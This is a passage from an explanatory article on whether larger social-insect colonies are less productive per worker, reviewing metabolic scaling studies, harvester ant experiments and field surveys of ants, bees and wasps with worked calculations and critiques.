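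Other studies of *Polybia occidentalis* had similar results. Bouwma and colleagues describe a 2005 study that used the 25-day design with many more colonies than in 1996. Infection with gregarines, a group of single-celled parasites, lowered output per wasp, while colony size had no significant effect. In a 2004 study, larger colonies raised their brood to maturity faster.

These experiments controlled each colony's stage but did not assign its size. A large swarm may come from a colony that was already healthier or had better queens, which would make large size look more productive than it is. The 25-day experiments also ended before any new adults emerged, so the colonies had not yet raised males and future queens, the output Michener most wanted to know about.

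## 2010 to 2013: colonies found to use energy as single organisms do

The wasp experiments measured what colonies produced but not how much energy they used to produce it, and efficiency depends on both. In 2010 biologists began to compare the energy use of whole colonies, treating each colony as if it were one animal. They found that larger colonies tend to use less energy per gram. This could mean that large colonies are more efficient, or only that they do less.

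### The three-quarter-power pattern

A large animal uses more energy than a small one, but less per gram. An early explanation, the "surface law", was that a warm body loses heat through its surface, which grows more slowly than its volume. An animal 16 times as heavy as another of the same shape has about 6.3 times the surface area (16^(2/3)), so it should need about 6.3 times the energy.

In 1932 Max Kleiber, who worked on farm animals at what is now the University of California, Davis, tested this on 13 data points for animals ranging from a dove to a steer. The best-fitting exponent was 0.74, according to a review, *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026). Kleiber later rounded it to 3/4 and saw little point in arguing over the difference. With an exponent of 3/4, an animal with 16 times the mass uses 8 times the energy, or half as much per gram.

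Biologists have since found similar patterns in cold-blooded animals, plants and single-celled organisms, but the exponent varies and is close to 1 in fish. Nobody has settled the cause. Some explanations rely on geometry, such as the body's surface or the network of vessels that supplies its tissues. Others propose that natural selection may favour fast growth more strongly in small animals than in large ones.

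The geometric explanations don't fit an ant colony. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* points out that an ant in a large laboratory colony can get as much oxygen and food as one in a small colony. Pequeno and Glazier (2025), in *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants*, note that a colony grows by adding separate bodies. Twice as many ants have twice the total surface area, so geometry alone would give an exponent of 1.

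### Five predictions for whole colonies

Chen Hou, Michael Kaspari, Hannah Vander Zanden and James Gillooly (2010), in *Energetic basis of colonial living in social insects*, nevertheless applied the theory to colonies. They used the mass of the whole colony where the equations normally use the mass of one body. They compiled data from 168 species of ants, termites, bees and wasps, and tested five predictions about energy use, production of new biomass, lifespan, growth, and how much a colony devotes to reproduction.

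If an organism's energy use rises with the three-quarter power of its mass, and energy use limits how fast it can make new tissue, then production should also rise with the three-quarter power. Energy use per gram falls with the one-quarter power of mass, so biological processes should run more slowly in a larger organism, and lifespan should rise with the one-quarter power. An organism with 16 times the mass of another should live twice as long.

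| Property of the colony | Predicted exponent | Exponent found | 95% confidence interval | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic rate (energy use) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 to 1.08 | 12 colonies |
| Biomass production | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 16 colonies |
| Lifespan | 0.25 | 0.24 | | |

The lifespan result may explain why an ant queen can live for 20 or 30 years, far longer than other insects of her size. Gillooly told Live Science, for its article *Insect Colonies Function Like Superorganisms*, that this is about what one would expect if the queen is the ovary of a much larger organism. With an exponent of 0.24, an organism 10,000 times as heavy as the queen should live about nine times as long as a solitary animal of her weight.

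The energy result rests on only 12 colonies, so it is much less certain than the figure of 168 species suggests. The interval includes both 0.75 and 1, and at 1 a large colony uses as much energy per gram as a small one. Within that interval, a colony with 16 times the mass of another could use anywhere from 4.6 to 20 times the energy. According to Pequeno and Glazier, exponents for individual animals mostly fall between 0.5 and 1, and the interval covers nearly all of that range. The data were therefore consistent with the theory, but also with almost any other animal-like pattern. The production result is firmer because its interval ends just below 1.

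Later data make the energy saving more convincing. Pequeno and Glazier gathered measurements for 51 ant species and allowed for how closely the species were related. They estimated an exponent of 0.69 for species that feed mostly on plant foods and 0.81 for those that feed mostly on prey. In a separate comparison, the exponent was 0.75 for species whose workers are all alike and 0.89 for species whose workers differ in size or shape. Only the last estimate has an interval that reaches 1 (0.79 to 1.00). Pequeno and Glazier conclude that heavier colonies use less energy per gram, but that no single exponent applies to all colonies, contrary to what Hou and colleagues had suggested.

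Most of the colonies measured had no more than a few hundred ants, because a whole colony has to fit in a sealed chamber. For a few species, the researchers divided colonies into two or three parts and averaged the results. Ant colonies can have hundreds of millions of members, so the energy use of the very large colonies that make Michener's finding puzzling is still mostly unknown.

### Why a colony would stop growing

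Hou and colleagues also adapted an equation for the growth of an animal's body. If *n* is the number of workers, the colony grows at the rate

d*n*/d*t* = *a* × *n*^(3/4) − *b* × *n*

The first term is the number of new workers the colony can raise per day, which rises with the three-quarter power of its size. The second is the amount needed to maintain the existing workforce, and it rises in direct proportion to size. In the simplest case, *b* is the fraction of workers that die each day and need replacing.

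Growth stops when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by *b* × *n*^(3/4) gives *n*^(1/4) = *a*/*b*, so the final size is

*N* = (*a*/*b*)^4

If *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.05 per day, *a*/*b* is 5 and the colony stops growing at 625 workers. The table shows such a colony as it grows.

| Workers | New workers per day | Losses per day | Net growth per day | New workers per day, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
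| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.125 |
| 81 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.083 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 0.063 |
| 625 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 0 | 0.050 |

Starting from one worker, the colony reaches 100 workers after about two months but takes nearly a year to reach 600.

Total production rises up to 625 workers, but the surplus left after replacing dead workers peaks at about 3.3 workers a day, when the colony has 198 workers, and then falls to zero. Whether output appears to keep growing with colony size therefore depends on which of the two a researcher measures. The surplus may matter more to natural selection, because a colony needs one to raise males and future queens without shrinking. On these figures, a colony of 198 workers could raise more of them than a colony of 600.

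The final size is sensitive to the numbers in the equation. If each worker raised 10% more young, the colony would stop growing at 915 workers instead of 625. The exponent matters even more. With the same *a* and *b*, an exponent of 2/3 gives a final size of 125 workers, and 0.81, the exponent Hou and colleagues found for energy use, gives about 4,800. With an exponent of 1, the colony has no final size and grows exponentially as long as *a* is larger than *b*. Since 1 lies inside their confidence interval, the energy data alone don't establish that a colony must stop growing.

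Real colonies do stop growing, and the growth rates of whole colonies were "nearly indistinguishable" from those of individual organisms, according to UF Health's *New study suggests theory for insect colonies as 'superorganisms'*, a statement from Gillooly's university. But a colony would also grow fast and then level off if its queen reached her maximum laying rate, or if it ran out of food nearby. *An Integrated Perspective* warns that a good general fit between a model and data on metabolism and life history does not prove that the model has the right cause, because so many traits change together with size.

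### Output per worker and output per unit of energy

Michener divided output by the number of females. Dividing it by energy use can give a different answer. In the data of Hou and colleagues, a colony with 16 times the mass of another produces about 10 times as much new biomass and uses about 9.4 times as much energy. Per gram of colony, that is 62% as much new biomass and 59% as much energy, so the larger colony produces only about 6% more per unit of energy.

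On that reading, a large colony is a slower organism but no more wasteful, because its members use less energy as well as producing less. This would weaken the paradox, since a colony short of food would gain nothing by being small. A colony with plenty of food but few workers would still do better with more output per worker.

The near-perfect match is partly luck, however. Both exponents come from small samples, and the difference between them is more uncertain than either one. Treating the two samples as independent gives a rough 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.31 for the difference. A colony ten times as heavy might therefore produce between about half and twice as much per unit of energy as the lighter one.

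Production is also the harder of the two to measure. Hou and colleagues estimated it from egg counts, which don't show how many eggs survive. If the heaviest colonies raised 90% of their eggs and colonies a thousand times lighter raised only 45%, the true exponent for surviving young would be 0.93, not 0.83, and production per gram would hardly fall with colony size. If large colonies instead lost or ate a larger share of their eggs than small ones, the true exponent would be below 0.83.

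Lifespan also affects the comparison. The colony with 16 times the mass produces 62% as much per gram each day, but with a lifespan exponent of 0.24 it lives 1.9 times as long. Over its whole life it would produce about 20% more per gram than the smaller one. Among animals in general, small species reproduce quickly and die young, while large ones reproduce slowly for longer, and the two differences roughly cancel out. A mouse produces far more offspring per gram in a year than an elephant does, and biologists do not usually consider this a paradox. Michener counted the brood present on one day, so he could not have detected a benefit from a longer life.

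This argument applies to differences between species. Hou and colleagues pooled many species, so their results neither confirm nor refute Michener's claim about colonies of the same species.

### Energy and brood in one ant species

Cao and Dornhaus (2013), in *Larger laboratory colonies consume proportionally less energy*, measured the energy use of colonies of a single species, *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant that nests in ready-made cavities. They used respirometry, which estimates energy use from the gases that animals breathe in and out, and counted the workers and the brood.

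Energy use rose with colony size to the power of 0.78, close to the figure Hou and colleagues had found across species. The number of brood rose with the number of workers to the power of only 0.49, so a colony with four times as many workers had about twice as many brood. At that exponent, each additional worker is associated with about half as many extra brood as the colony's average per worker.

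The table shows what each pair of exponents implies when a colony doubles in size. Size means mass in the first column of results and number of workers in the second, on the assumption that mass rises in proportion to the number of workers.

| When colony size doubles | Across species (Hou and colleagues) | Within *T. rugatulus* (Cao and Dornhaus) |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | × 1.75 | × 1.72 |
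| Total output | × 1.78 | × 1.40 |
| Energy use per gram or per worker | 88% | 86% |
| Output per gram or per worker | 89% | 70% |
| Output per unit of energy | 101% | 82% |

The two studies had similar results for energy but not for output. In *T. rugatulus*, a colony with twice the workers has 70% as much brood per worker and 82% as much per unit of energy. It uses less energy per worker, but the saving is too small to make up for the drop in brood. Over a tenfold difference in size, brood per unit of energy would fall by about half. From energy use alone, a biologist might have concluded that larger colonies of these ants were more efficient.

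Some of the energy saving could come from having less brood, because larvae use energy and workers with fewer larvae to feed have less to do. That part of the saving would then be a result of low output rather than a benefit that offsets it.

Respirometry also leaves out the food energy stored in brood, but this makes little difference here. Suppose a colony burns nine units of energy for every unit it stores in brood. If the colony doubles in size, the share of its total energy that goes into brood falls to 83% of what it was, almost the same as the 82% in the table.

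A more serious problem is that Cao and Dornhaus compared the energy a colony used over a period with the brood in its nest at one time. If larger colonies raised their brood faster, this comparison would understate their output.

In other experiments on the same species, reported in the dissertation *The Effects of Colony Size and Social Density*, Cao (2013) found that colonies used more energy when the ants were more crowded. Colonies in the field kept a fairly constant density whatever their size, so a laboratory that gave every colony the same nest would crowd the large ones unnaturally and hide part of their energy saving. Cao also found that workers with more contacts spent less time caring for brood, so crowding might reduce output as well.

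Fewell and Harrison (2016), in the review *Scaling of work and energy use in social insect colonies*, report that colonies that use less energy per gram as they grow tend to produce brood as efficiently as before, or more so. They see this as evidence that larger colonies organise their work better. If size merely limited what a colony could do, its production should fall along with its energy use. The *T. rugatulus* result is an exception, but biologists had examined too few species in detail to say how common such exceptions are.

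### Is a colony one organism?

Biologists had compared insect colonies to organisms for a century. William Morton Wheeler published "The ant-colony as an organism" in 1911, and the word "superorganism" came to mean a colony whose members work together like the cells of a body. Gillooly said the comparison had mostly been a metaphor until the 2010 study quantified it.

In a second paper that year, *Eusocial insects as superorganisms*, Gillooly, Hou and Kaspari argued that the results supported both the superorganism view and colony-level selection, the idea that natural selection acts on differences between whole colonies. If colonies compete and reproduce as units, selection could shape a colony's use of energy just as it shapes a body's. In the university's statement, Kaspari made the more modest claim that any theory of social life should be consistent with the similarities in how social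 and solitary organisms use energy.

Edward O. Wilson, who had helped make the decline Michener reported a textbook rule, praised the study for its originality and importance. Jerome Rozen, who studied solitary bees at the American Museum of Natural History, told Live Science that the approach was valid but did not "conform to reality", because it combined insects with very different degrees of social life and did not follow any particular species. His objection was fair, because when Cao and Dornhaus studied a single species, they found much the same energy exponent but a different production exponent.

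More seriously, similar exponents can have different causes. Suppose each ant's energy use follows the three-quarter power of its own body mass, and the ants have no effect on one another. A colony of 1,000 ants weighing 1 milligram each weighs 1 gram. A colony of another species, with 1,000 ants weighing 16 milligrams each, weighs 16 times as much and uses 8 times the energy. These two colonies fit Kleiber's pattern exactly, although they have the same number of members and neither gains anything from working together. A colony of 16,000 of the small ants would also weigh 16 grams, but would use 16 times the energy of the first colony.

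Jonathan Shik and colleagues, including Hou, Kaspari and Gillooly, developed this approach in *Towards a general life-history model of the superorganism* (2012) to predict the survival, growth and reproduction of ant colonies from the body sizes and metabolic rates of individual ants. Their model predicts that smaller colonies use more energy per gram, "live faster" and die younger, and data from a range of species supported it. The traits of individual ants explained much of the variation among colonies. Pequeno and Glazier cite the paper for its finding that heavier colonies tend to have larger ants, which use less energy per gram.

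The 2012 model therefore helps explain the energy pattern across species, but it weakens the case for colony-level selection. If heavy colonies use less energy per gram because their ants are bigger, the pattern is little evidence of how well the ants cooperate, or of what would happen if a colony had more of them. But body size alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. For it to produce an exponent of 0.81, the mass of a typical worker would have to rise with about the 0.76 power of colony mass. Colonies 1,000 times as heavy would need workers nearly 200 times as heavy, and only about five times as many of them.

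Differences in body size between species also cannot explain the energy saving in *T. rugatulus*, because all the colonies belong to one species. Unless workers in larger colonies happen to be heavier, something about living in a larger group must lower the average worker's energy use.

The superorganism interpretation still has supporters. *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* (2024) found an exponent of 0.72 in ant colonies and concluded that ants regulate their energy use as a colony, not as individuals. That may be true, but an exponent near three-quarters is weak evidence for it, since independent ants of different sizes can produce the same exponent. The evidence would be stronger if individual ants changed their behavior when their colony grew or shrank.

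## 2010 to 2025: why ants in larger colonies use less energy each

Biologists at Arizona State University studied energy use in colonies of *Pogonomyrmex californicus*, a seed-eating harvester ant from California. In 2010 they compared colonies of different sizes, and in 2017 they reported what happened when they cut colonies in half. Both studies found that larger colonies use less energy per gram, but the reason is still unsettled.

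### How to measure a colony's energy use

The Arizona researchers used respirometry, which estimates energy use from gas exchange. *Metabolic and behavioral integration in social insect colonies* (Waters, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2010 study, describes the procedure. Waters put whole nests, including queens, brood, seeds and foraging area, into a one-litre airtight chamber. Air without carbon dioxide flowed in, and an infrared analyser measured the carbon dioxide in the air flowing out. After a day or two, Waters took the ants out to count and weigh them, then put the empty nest back in the chamber to measure how much of the carbon dioxide had come from seeds and debris.

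The 13 colonies were all ten months old, had more food than they could eat, and contained 95 to 659 ants, including brood. Energy use rose in proportion to colony mass raised to the power of 0.75, close to the exponent found across species. The standard error of 0.09 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. With an exponent of 0.75, a colony of twice the mass uses 16% less energy per gram.

The four colonies lighter than half a gram used an average of 1.7 milliwatts per gram, while the nine heavier than one gram used about 1.2, roughly a third less. Among those nine, energy use per gram showed no clear trend with size, and two colonies of 1.7 and 1.8 grams differed by a factor of two. The data are therefore good evidence that very small colonies use more energy per gram, but weak evidence that this figure keeps falling with size.

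Worker mass showed no significant trend with colony size, so heavier workers do not explain the saving here, though they might across species. The proportions of workers, larvae and pupae showed no significant trend either. Waters also added up the energy that each colony's members should use given their body masses. These predicted totals rose in direct proportion to colony mass, with an exponent of 1.00.

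### Cutting colonies in half

This kind of comparison cannot show that living in a larger colony causes each ant to use less energy. The colonies were all the same age, so the largest had also grown the fastest. Ants in some colonies may have burned less energy from the start, which left more for growth and made those colonies larger.

In *Differentiating causality and correlation in allometric scaling*, Waters, Ochs, Fewell and colleagues (2017) measured energy use in 12 colonies, removed half the workers, larvae and pupae from each, and measured again. Each colony kept its queens and its nest. The halved colonies used more energy per gram than before, which suggests that low energy use is not a fixed trait of a colony. Handling alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because the researchers had also taken workers out and put them back before the first measurement.

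*Scaling of ant colony interaction networks* (Toth, Fewell and Waters, 2023) reports that the rise matched the power law's prediction. *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors*, by Porfiri and colleagues, gives an exponent of 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.85, based on 16 of the 24 measurements. At 0.72, halving a colony should raise its energy use per gram by about 21%, with a range of 11% to 33% across the interval.

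Waters and colleagues found that crowding could not explain the result. A shortage of food or oxygen could not explain it either, since every colony had plenty of both. But unlike a colony that was always small, a halved colony has just lost half its members, and Waters and colleagues suggest that it may have put more energy into brood care and growth. If so, part of the rise may be a response to the loss and might fade as the colony recovered. Adding ants to a colony would be a useful check, because energy use per gram should then fall.

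### Slower and idler ants

Waters tracked more than 1,200 ants in eight colonies for a minute each. Average speed did not fall significantly with colony size, so the results did not confirm the simplest explanation, that ants in larger colonies use less energy because they move less. But movement was more unequal in the larger colonies, where a few ants did much of the walking and most hardly moved. In the smallest colony, ants moving at twice any given speed were about three-quarters as common as ants moving at that speed, compared with only 40% as common in the largest.

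Differences in walking can account for only part of the saving. An ant running at full speed uses about six times as much energy as a resting one, but Waters calculated that it would have to use 25 times as much for those differences to produce an exponent of 0.75.

The halving experiment is a more serious problem for this explanation. Before the halving, larger colonies had lower median walking speeds and a larger share of stationary ants, as expected. But when Waters and colleagues halved the colonies, both energy use per gram and the share of stationary ants went up. If idleness fully explained why larger colonies use less energy per gram, the share of stationary ants should have fallen. Some activities that use a lot of energy, such as feeding larvae, involve little walking, and larvae use energy to grow while staying still.

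The evidence for slower movement is also inconsistent. Porfiri and colleagues re-analysed 16 videos from the same experiment, eight of whole colonies and eight of halved ones, and found that neither the average nor the median distance walked changed with colony size.

Workers from larger colonies don't seem to have slower metabolisms either. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* reports no significant relationship between colony size and individual workers' resting energy use per gram. The energy saving probably depends on what ants do inside the colony.

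### Contacts between ants

Ants change their behavior when they meet one another, so colony size might affect them through these contacts. Toth and colleagues studied 30-second videos of five colonies before and after each colony was halved, and recorded by hand each time one ant touched another with its antennae. There were about 1.2 contacts per ant in each video, whatever the colony's size. In a simulation of ants wandering at random in the same space, contacts per ant rose steeply as the group grew. Real ants seem to avoid some contacts, as they often stood side by side or crossed paths without touching.

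After the halving, 5% of the possible pairs of ants made contact, up from 2%, and colonies where a larger share of pairs made contact used more energy per gram. Toth and colleagues suggest that ants in large colonies are less exposed to one another, so they react less to stray signals and switch tasks less often.

But this correlation could result from arithmetic alone. A colony of 100 ants has 4,950 possible pairs, so 122 contacts between different pairs would connect 2.5% of them. A colony of 50 has 1,225 possible pairs, and 61 contacts would connect 5%. The smaller colony's share is twice as large, even though its ants average the same number of contacts each. Any quantity that falls as colonies grow will be correlated with energy use per gram, whether or not it affects that energy use.

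The number of ants that touched nobody is more informative. It rose with the number of workers to the power of 1.41, so a colony twice the size had about 2.7 times as many of these ants. This fits the idea that a larger share of workers is inactive in larger colonies. However, an ant that touches nobody for 30 seconds may still be busy, and the estimate comes from only five colonies, each filmed at two sizes.

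### Active ants that switch each other off

Porfiri and colleagues proposed that contact can make ants idle through *reverse social contagion*, in which two active ants meet and one of them stops. This is the opposite of ordinary social contagion, in which an idle ant meets a forager and starts to forage. If ants meet more often in larger colonies, a smaller share of them should be active at any time.

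Suppose a colony has *N* ants, of which *A* are active, and *E* pairs of ants are in contact at a given moment. Each ant then has 2*E*/*N* contacts on average. A fraction *A*/*N* of these are with active ants, so the number of contacts that active ants have with one another is *A* × (2*E*/*N*) × (*A*/*N*). Ants also become active spontaneously, at a rate the model takes to be proportional to *N*. The number of active ants is steady when stopping and starting balance:

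2*EA*² / *N*² = *qN*

Here *q* is a constant that depends on how readily ants start and stop. Solving for *A* gives

*A* = √(*qN*³ / 2*E*)

If *E* rises in direct proportion to *N*, so does *A*, and the active share stays the same. In the videos, however, *E* rose with *N* to the power of 1.47, because the ants stayed gathered in a few places as the colony grew. The number of active ants should then rise with *N* to the power of (3 − 1.47)/2, or about 0.77. With the constants Porfiri and colleagues estimated, about two-thirds of the ants are active in a colony of 50, and about two-fifths in a colony of 400.

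To turn activity into energy use, they borrowed a formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function. It normally relates a factory's output to its labour and capital. They treated active ants as the labour and idle ants as the capital:

energy use = constant × (active ants)^0.85 × (idle ants)^0.15

This formula predicts that energy use rises with colony mass to the power of about 0.80, which is within the interval around the measured 0.72. But it has no physiological basis, and it implies that a colony in which every ant rests uses no energy. Adding up each ant's energy use would be more natural. Porfiri and colleagues estimated that an extra active ant adds nearly three times as much to a colony's energy use as an extra idle one. With that ratio, the sum gives an exponent of about 0.88 for colonies of 50 to 400 ants, so idleness explains less than half of the saving.

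For the model to predict an energy saving, contacts must also rise faster than the number of ants, but Toth and colleagues found that they rose only in proportion. Porfiri and colleagues counted the pairs of ants within 6 millimetres of each other at each moment, so two ants resting together were counted repeatedly, while Toth and colleagues counted separate touches. Each group also tried the other kind of count and got much the same exponents, so the disagreement remains.

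This explanation also fits poorly with the halving experiment. In the model, halving a colony should raise the active share of its ants by about 18%, but Waters and colleagues found more stationary ants afterwards. Porfiri and colleagues inferred the switching off from colony totals, and have not shown directly that an ant is more likely to stop after it meets an active nestmate.

The calculation is adapted from a theory of cities, in which travel costs more per person as the population grows. In the theory's simplest version, people travel to meet others until the cost of travel equals the benefit of the meetings. The number of meetings is proportional to *N*²/area, and the total cost of travel to *N* × √area. Setting the two equal, the area grows with the two-thirds power of population and the total cost of travel with the four-thirds power. Doubling a city's population then raises the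 cost of travel per person by 26%. Models of modern cities give a power of 7/6, or a 12% rise. In the harvester ants, doubling the colony's size lowers energy use per gram by about 18%.

The contrast arises because the models make different assumptions about meetings. In the city model, people benefit from meeting, so they have more reason to travel when there are more people to meet. In the ant model, when two active ants meet, one of them stops.

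### Is an idle worker waste or insurance?

Idle ants are common even in small colonies. Mason, Kwapich and Tschinkel (2015), in *Respiration, worker body size, tempo and activity in whole colonies of ants*, cite an estimate that the average worker is not moving 70 to 75% of the time.

A colony that leaves a larger share of its ants idle uses less energy per ant, but it also produces less per unit of energy. Suppose only active ants produce anything, and they use three times as much energy as idle ones. In the reverse-contagion model, a colony of 100 has about 56 active ants and a colony of 200 has about 96. Output per ant is 15% lower in the larger colony, but energy use per ant is only 8% lower, because idle ants still use energy. Output per unit of energy therefore falls by about 8%.

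Idle workers could still be worth feeding if they replace others that die. Suppose 20 spare ants each eat one unit of food a day for 100 days, or 2,000 units in total. Suppose also that, without them, a disaster that killed 20 foragers in that time would make the colony lose brood worth 10,000 units. The spare ants would be worth keeping if the chance of such a disaster were above 20%.

This kind of insurance does not easily explain why a *larger* share of ants would be idle in a larger colony. If foragers die independently of one another, losses are more predictable in a large colony, so it needs a smaller share of spare ants. Insurance would explain the pattern only if it were against disasters that kill many ants at once, and if those disasters killed a larger share of the ants in larger colonies. Waters also considers the possibility that some work grows more slowly than the colony. A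 nest with one entrance, for example, might not need twice as many guards when the colony doubles. The extra ants would then be surplus labour, even if they later proved useful as a reserve.

Toth and colleagues suggest that ants staying out of the contact network may also stop a false alarm from spreading through the colony.

The halving experiment does not test whether idle ants are a reserve, because Waters and colleagues removed equal shares of workers and brood, so each remaining worker had about as many young to feed as before. A better test would be to remove only the busiest workers and see whether idle ones replaced them. It is also unclear how general the pattern is. Pequeno and Glazier note that, across species, the proportion of ants that forage has no obvious relationship with colony size, though data are scarce.

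### Colonies and clumps

The energy saving disappears when workers are separated from their colony. Waters took workers from three colonies and measured the energy use of 20 groups of 1 to 225 ants. Energy use rose with group mass to the power of 1.01, with a standard error of 0.03, so each gram of ants used about the same amount of energy in groups of any size.

Based on the lines fitted to the two sets of data, the removed workers also used 1.7 to 2 times as much energy per gram as a whole colony of the same mass, although some of this gap may come from differences in how Waters measured the two. Waters notes that ants separated from their colony often search constantly for a way back. If every ant is searching, adding more ants gives none of them a reason to rest.

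Fire ants show that cooperation alone is not enough to produce the saving. They link their bodies into rafts during floods and also form towers. In 2022 researchers reported that groups of fire ant workers in Atlanta used energy in proportion to their mass on dry land, at each of three temperatures. Ants in towers used about as much per gram as ants roaming freely, and ants in rafts used 43% more. Once the ants had settled, energy use per gram did not depend significantly on group size in either structure. Small rafts did use more per gram than large ones at first. Between 15 and 30 minutes into the test, a raft's energy use scaled with its mass to the power of 0.80. In the next 15 minutes the exponent rose to 0.91, which was not significantly different from 1. The sample was small, with 17 rafts and six towers.

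Unlike whole colonies, these groups had no queens or brood, so the workers had no one to feed or raise. Workers in a colony divide up tasks such as caring for larvae, finding food and clearing waste, and an ant whose task does not need doing can rest. The ants in a raft all have much the same task of holding on and staying afloat. The connections between members may matter too. Waters cites a similar result in colonial sea squirts, whose energy use follows roughly the three-quarter-power pattern only while shared blood vessels connect the individuals.

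However, larger colonies do not always use less energy for their mass, even when they have brood and a mixed workforce. Mason and colleagues collected colonies of 15 ant species in a Florida forest and measured their energy use in the laboratory, most with brood. Across species, energy use rose in direct proportion to colony mass (an exponent of 1.0). Colonies of large workers used less energy than colonies of small workers with the same total mass, and colonies of fast-running species used more than those of slow ones. The share of workers that were active made no difference.

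This result compares different species, while the harvester ant experiment compared colonies of one species, so the two do not conflict. The method may also have hidden lower energy use per ant in larger colonies. Mason and colleagues adjusted most colonies to about four parts workers to one part brood by weight, which would remove any effect of natural differences in brood. For three species with large colonies, they measured colony fragments. Any energy reduction that depends on living in a large colony would have disappeared in these fragments, as it did when harvester ant colonies were halved. Only 29 of the 56 colonies and fragments had a queen.

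### Different ways of life

Pequeno and Glazier estimated exponents for 51 species, partly from these Florida measurements, and their results suggest that the saving depends on how the ants live. The table also gives the intervals, and its last column shows what each exponent implies for a colony with ten times the mass of another.

| Species | Exponent | 95% interval | Energy use per gram in the heavier colony |
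|---|---|---|---|
| Feed mostly on plant foods | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 49% |
| Feed mostly on prey | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.89 | 65% |
| Workers all alike | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 56% |
| Workers differ in size or shape | 0.89 | 0.79 to 1.00 | 78% |

The rows overlap because each species has both a diet and a type of workforce. Pequeno and Glazier scored diet on a continuous scale, using forms of nitrogen that become more concentrated higher up the food chain. They split the species at the average only to illustrate the result. Direct diet scores existed for only 13 species, so they gave the others the average for their genus.

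The paper suggests that predators save less energy because prey is scattered and hard to predict, so a larger colony has to search a much wider area. Plant foods such as sugary sap are easier to find again. This explanation is untested because the paper had no data on how far the colonies foraged.

Colonies whose workers differ in size or shape saved less energy as they grew than colonies whose workers are alike, although biologists often expect division of labour to save energy. Pequeno and Glazier suggest that specialists may work at a consistently high rate and help the colony collect more food. How closely foragers coordinate had no detectable effect on the exponent. The sample ranged from ants that search alone to ants that follow long-lasting trails, but it did not include army ants, which are among the most coordinated foragers.

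## 2014 to 2022: the decline is tested across many species

In 2014 Kramer and colleagues reported that output per worker fell with colony size in six of eight ant species, much as Michener would have expected. In 2022 Jeanne and colleagues reviewed data on 80 species of ants, bees and wasps, including most of the eight that Kramer studied, and concluded that larger colonies are usually no less efficient than smaller ones. Much of the disagreement is about which nests to include and what to count as output.

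### Ants in acorns

The eight species nest in acorns, nuts and sticks on the floor of woods in Germany and the eastern United States. Their colonies average between 3 and 61 workers, depending on the species and site. This made them a good test of two explanations for small colonies. Rotting acorns and predators might keep killing workers before a colony grows large enough to run short of food, in which case output per worker should hold steady or rise with size. Or food might run short even at these sizes, and then output per worker should fall.

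*Demography in eusocial Hymenoptera* (Kramer, 2013), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The researchers collected more than 2,800 colonies in 12 samples. They counted each colony's adult workers and the new workers, males and queens it had raised, then calculated output by multiplying the counts of new ants by their average dry mass. Two of the species are slave-makers, whose captives from other species do the work, so for these they divided output by the number of captives. For one slave-maker they had only a count of the young.

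The scaling exponents ranged from 0.47 to 1.04, and the 95% interval lay entirely below 1 in seven of the 12 samples. Five species showed a clear decline in output per worker in every sample, while a sixth, *Temnothorax nylanderi*, showed it at only one of two sites. The exponent for *T. longispinosus* in New York was 0.84, so a colony of twice the size produced about 90% as much per worker.

A second analysis of the same ants gives weaker evidence of a general decline in output per worker. Output varied widely among small colonies, and some produced nothing. Kramer therefore fitted separate lines to the most productive colonies at each size, the least productive and the median. Output per worker tended to fall with size among the most productive colonies and to rise among the least productive. For the median colony, it fell significantly in two samples and rose significantly in three. The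 two analyses may differ because the first used logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it could not include colonies that had produced nothing. If most of those were small, leaving them out made small colonies look more productive than they were.

Kramer and colleagues suspected that food was the limit. These ants forage alone and don't lead nestmates to what they find. As a colony grows, its foragers use up the food nearby and have to walk further. A colony could avoid this by spreading over several nests, as some of these species do.

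To test whether spreading across several nests helps, the researchers compared the DNA of 565 workers from 195 nests of *T. longispinosus*. They treated closely related nests less than 5 metres apart as one colony. Under one grouping rule, output per worker declined less steeply in colonies with several nests than in those with one (*p* = 0.012). Under another rule, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.176). Fewer than 40 colonies had several nests under either rule, so this is weak evidence that food was the cause.

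Under the second rule, 89 of 193 nests were only part of a colony. This is also a problem for the main result, because a nest often had fewer workers than its colony.

### What a count of brood leaves out

Jeanne and colleagues first asked whether anything besides lower efficiency could explain the declines in Michener's data. In their invented example, described earlier, the larger colony has 1.75 brood per worker and the smaller one has 2.0, only because the count leaves out the adult males and future queens that the larger colony feeds.

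Something similar probably happened in the Massachusetts honey-bee hives that Michener used. He counted sealed brood cells in May, when strong colonies start raising males and weaker ones are still adding workers. Farrar, who collected the data, reported cutting the heads off the male brood at each census. So some colonies were already putting effort into males, which Michener's count left out.

Season could explain the decline Michener found in one Brazilian sweat bee, *Augochloropsis sparsilis*. He sampled its nests over more than four months, while founding females were probably dying and cells with pollen and young were accumulating. Late-season nests would then have few females and many full cells, whether or not small groups worked better. He collected another sweat bee from the same area within a single month and found no decline, although he had only nine nests.

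Michener pooled 49 colonies from 11 species of swarm-founding wasp and saw a decline in output per worker, but he did not test it statistically. When Jeanne and colleagues did, they found no significant effect of colony size, so there may be no decline in this case.

Walter Tschinkel dug up colonies of the Florida harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex badius*, and found that larger colonies had fewer brood per worker but more fat relative to their mass and more stored seeds per older worker. A researcher who counted only brood would conclude that the larger colonies were less productive.

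Missing some wasps in the count can create a false decline in brood per wasp, but only if a larger share of the wasps is away from small nests than from large ones. Suppose a nest of four wasps and a nest of 100 each have two brood per wasp, and one wasp is away from each nest when the collector arrives. The collector would then calculate 2.67 brood per wasp for the small nest and 2.02 for the large one. If a quarter of the wasps were away from each nest, both figures would rise equally.

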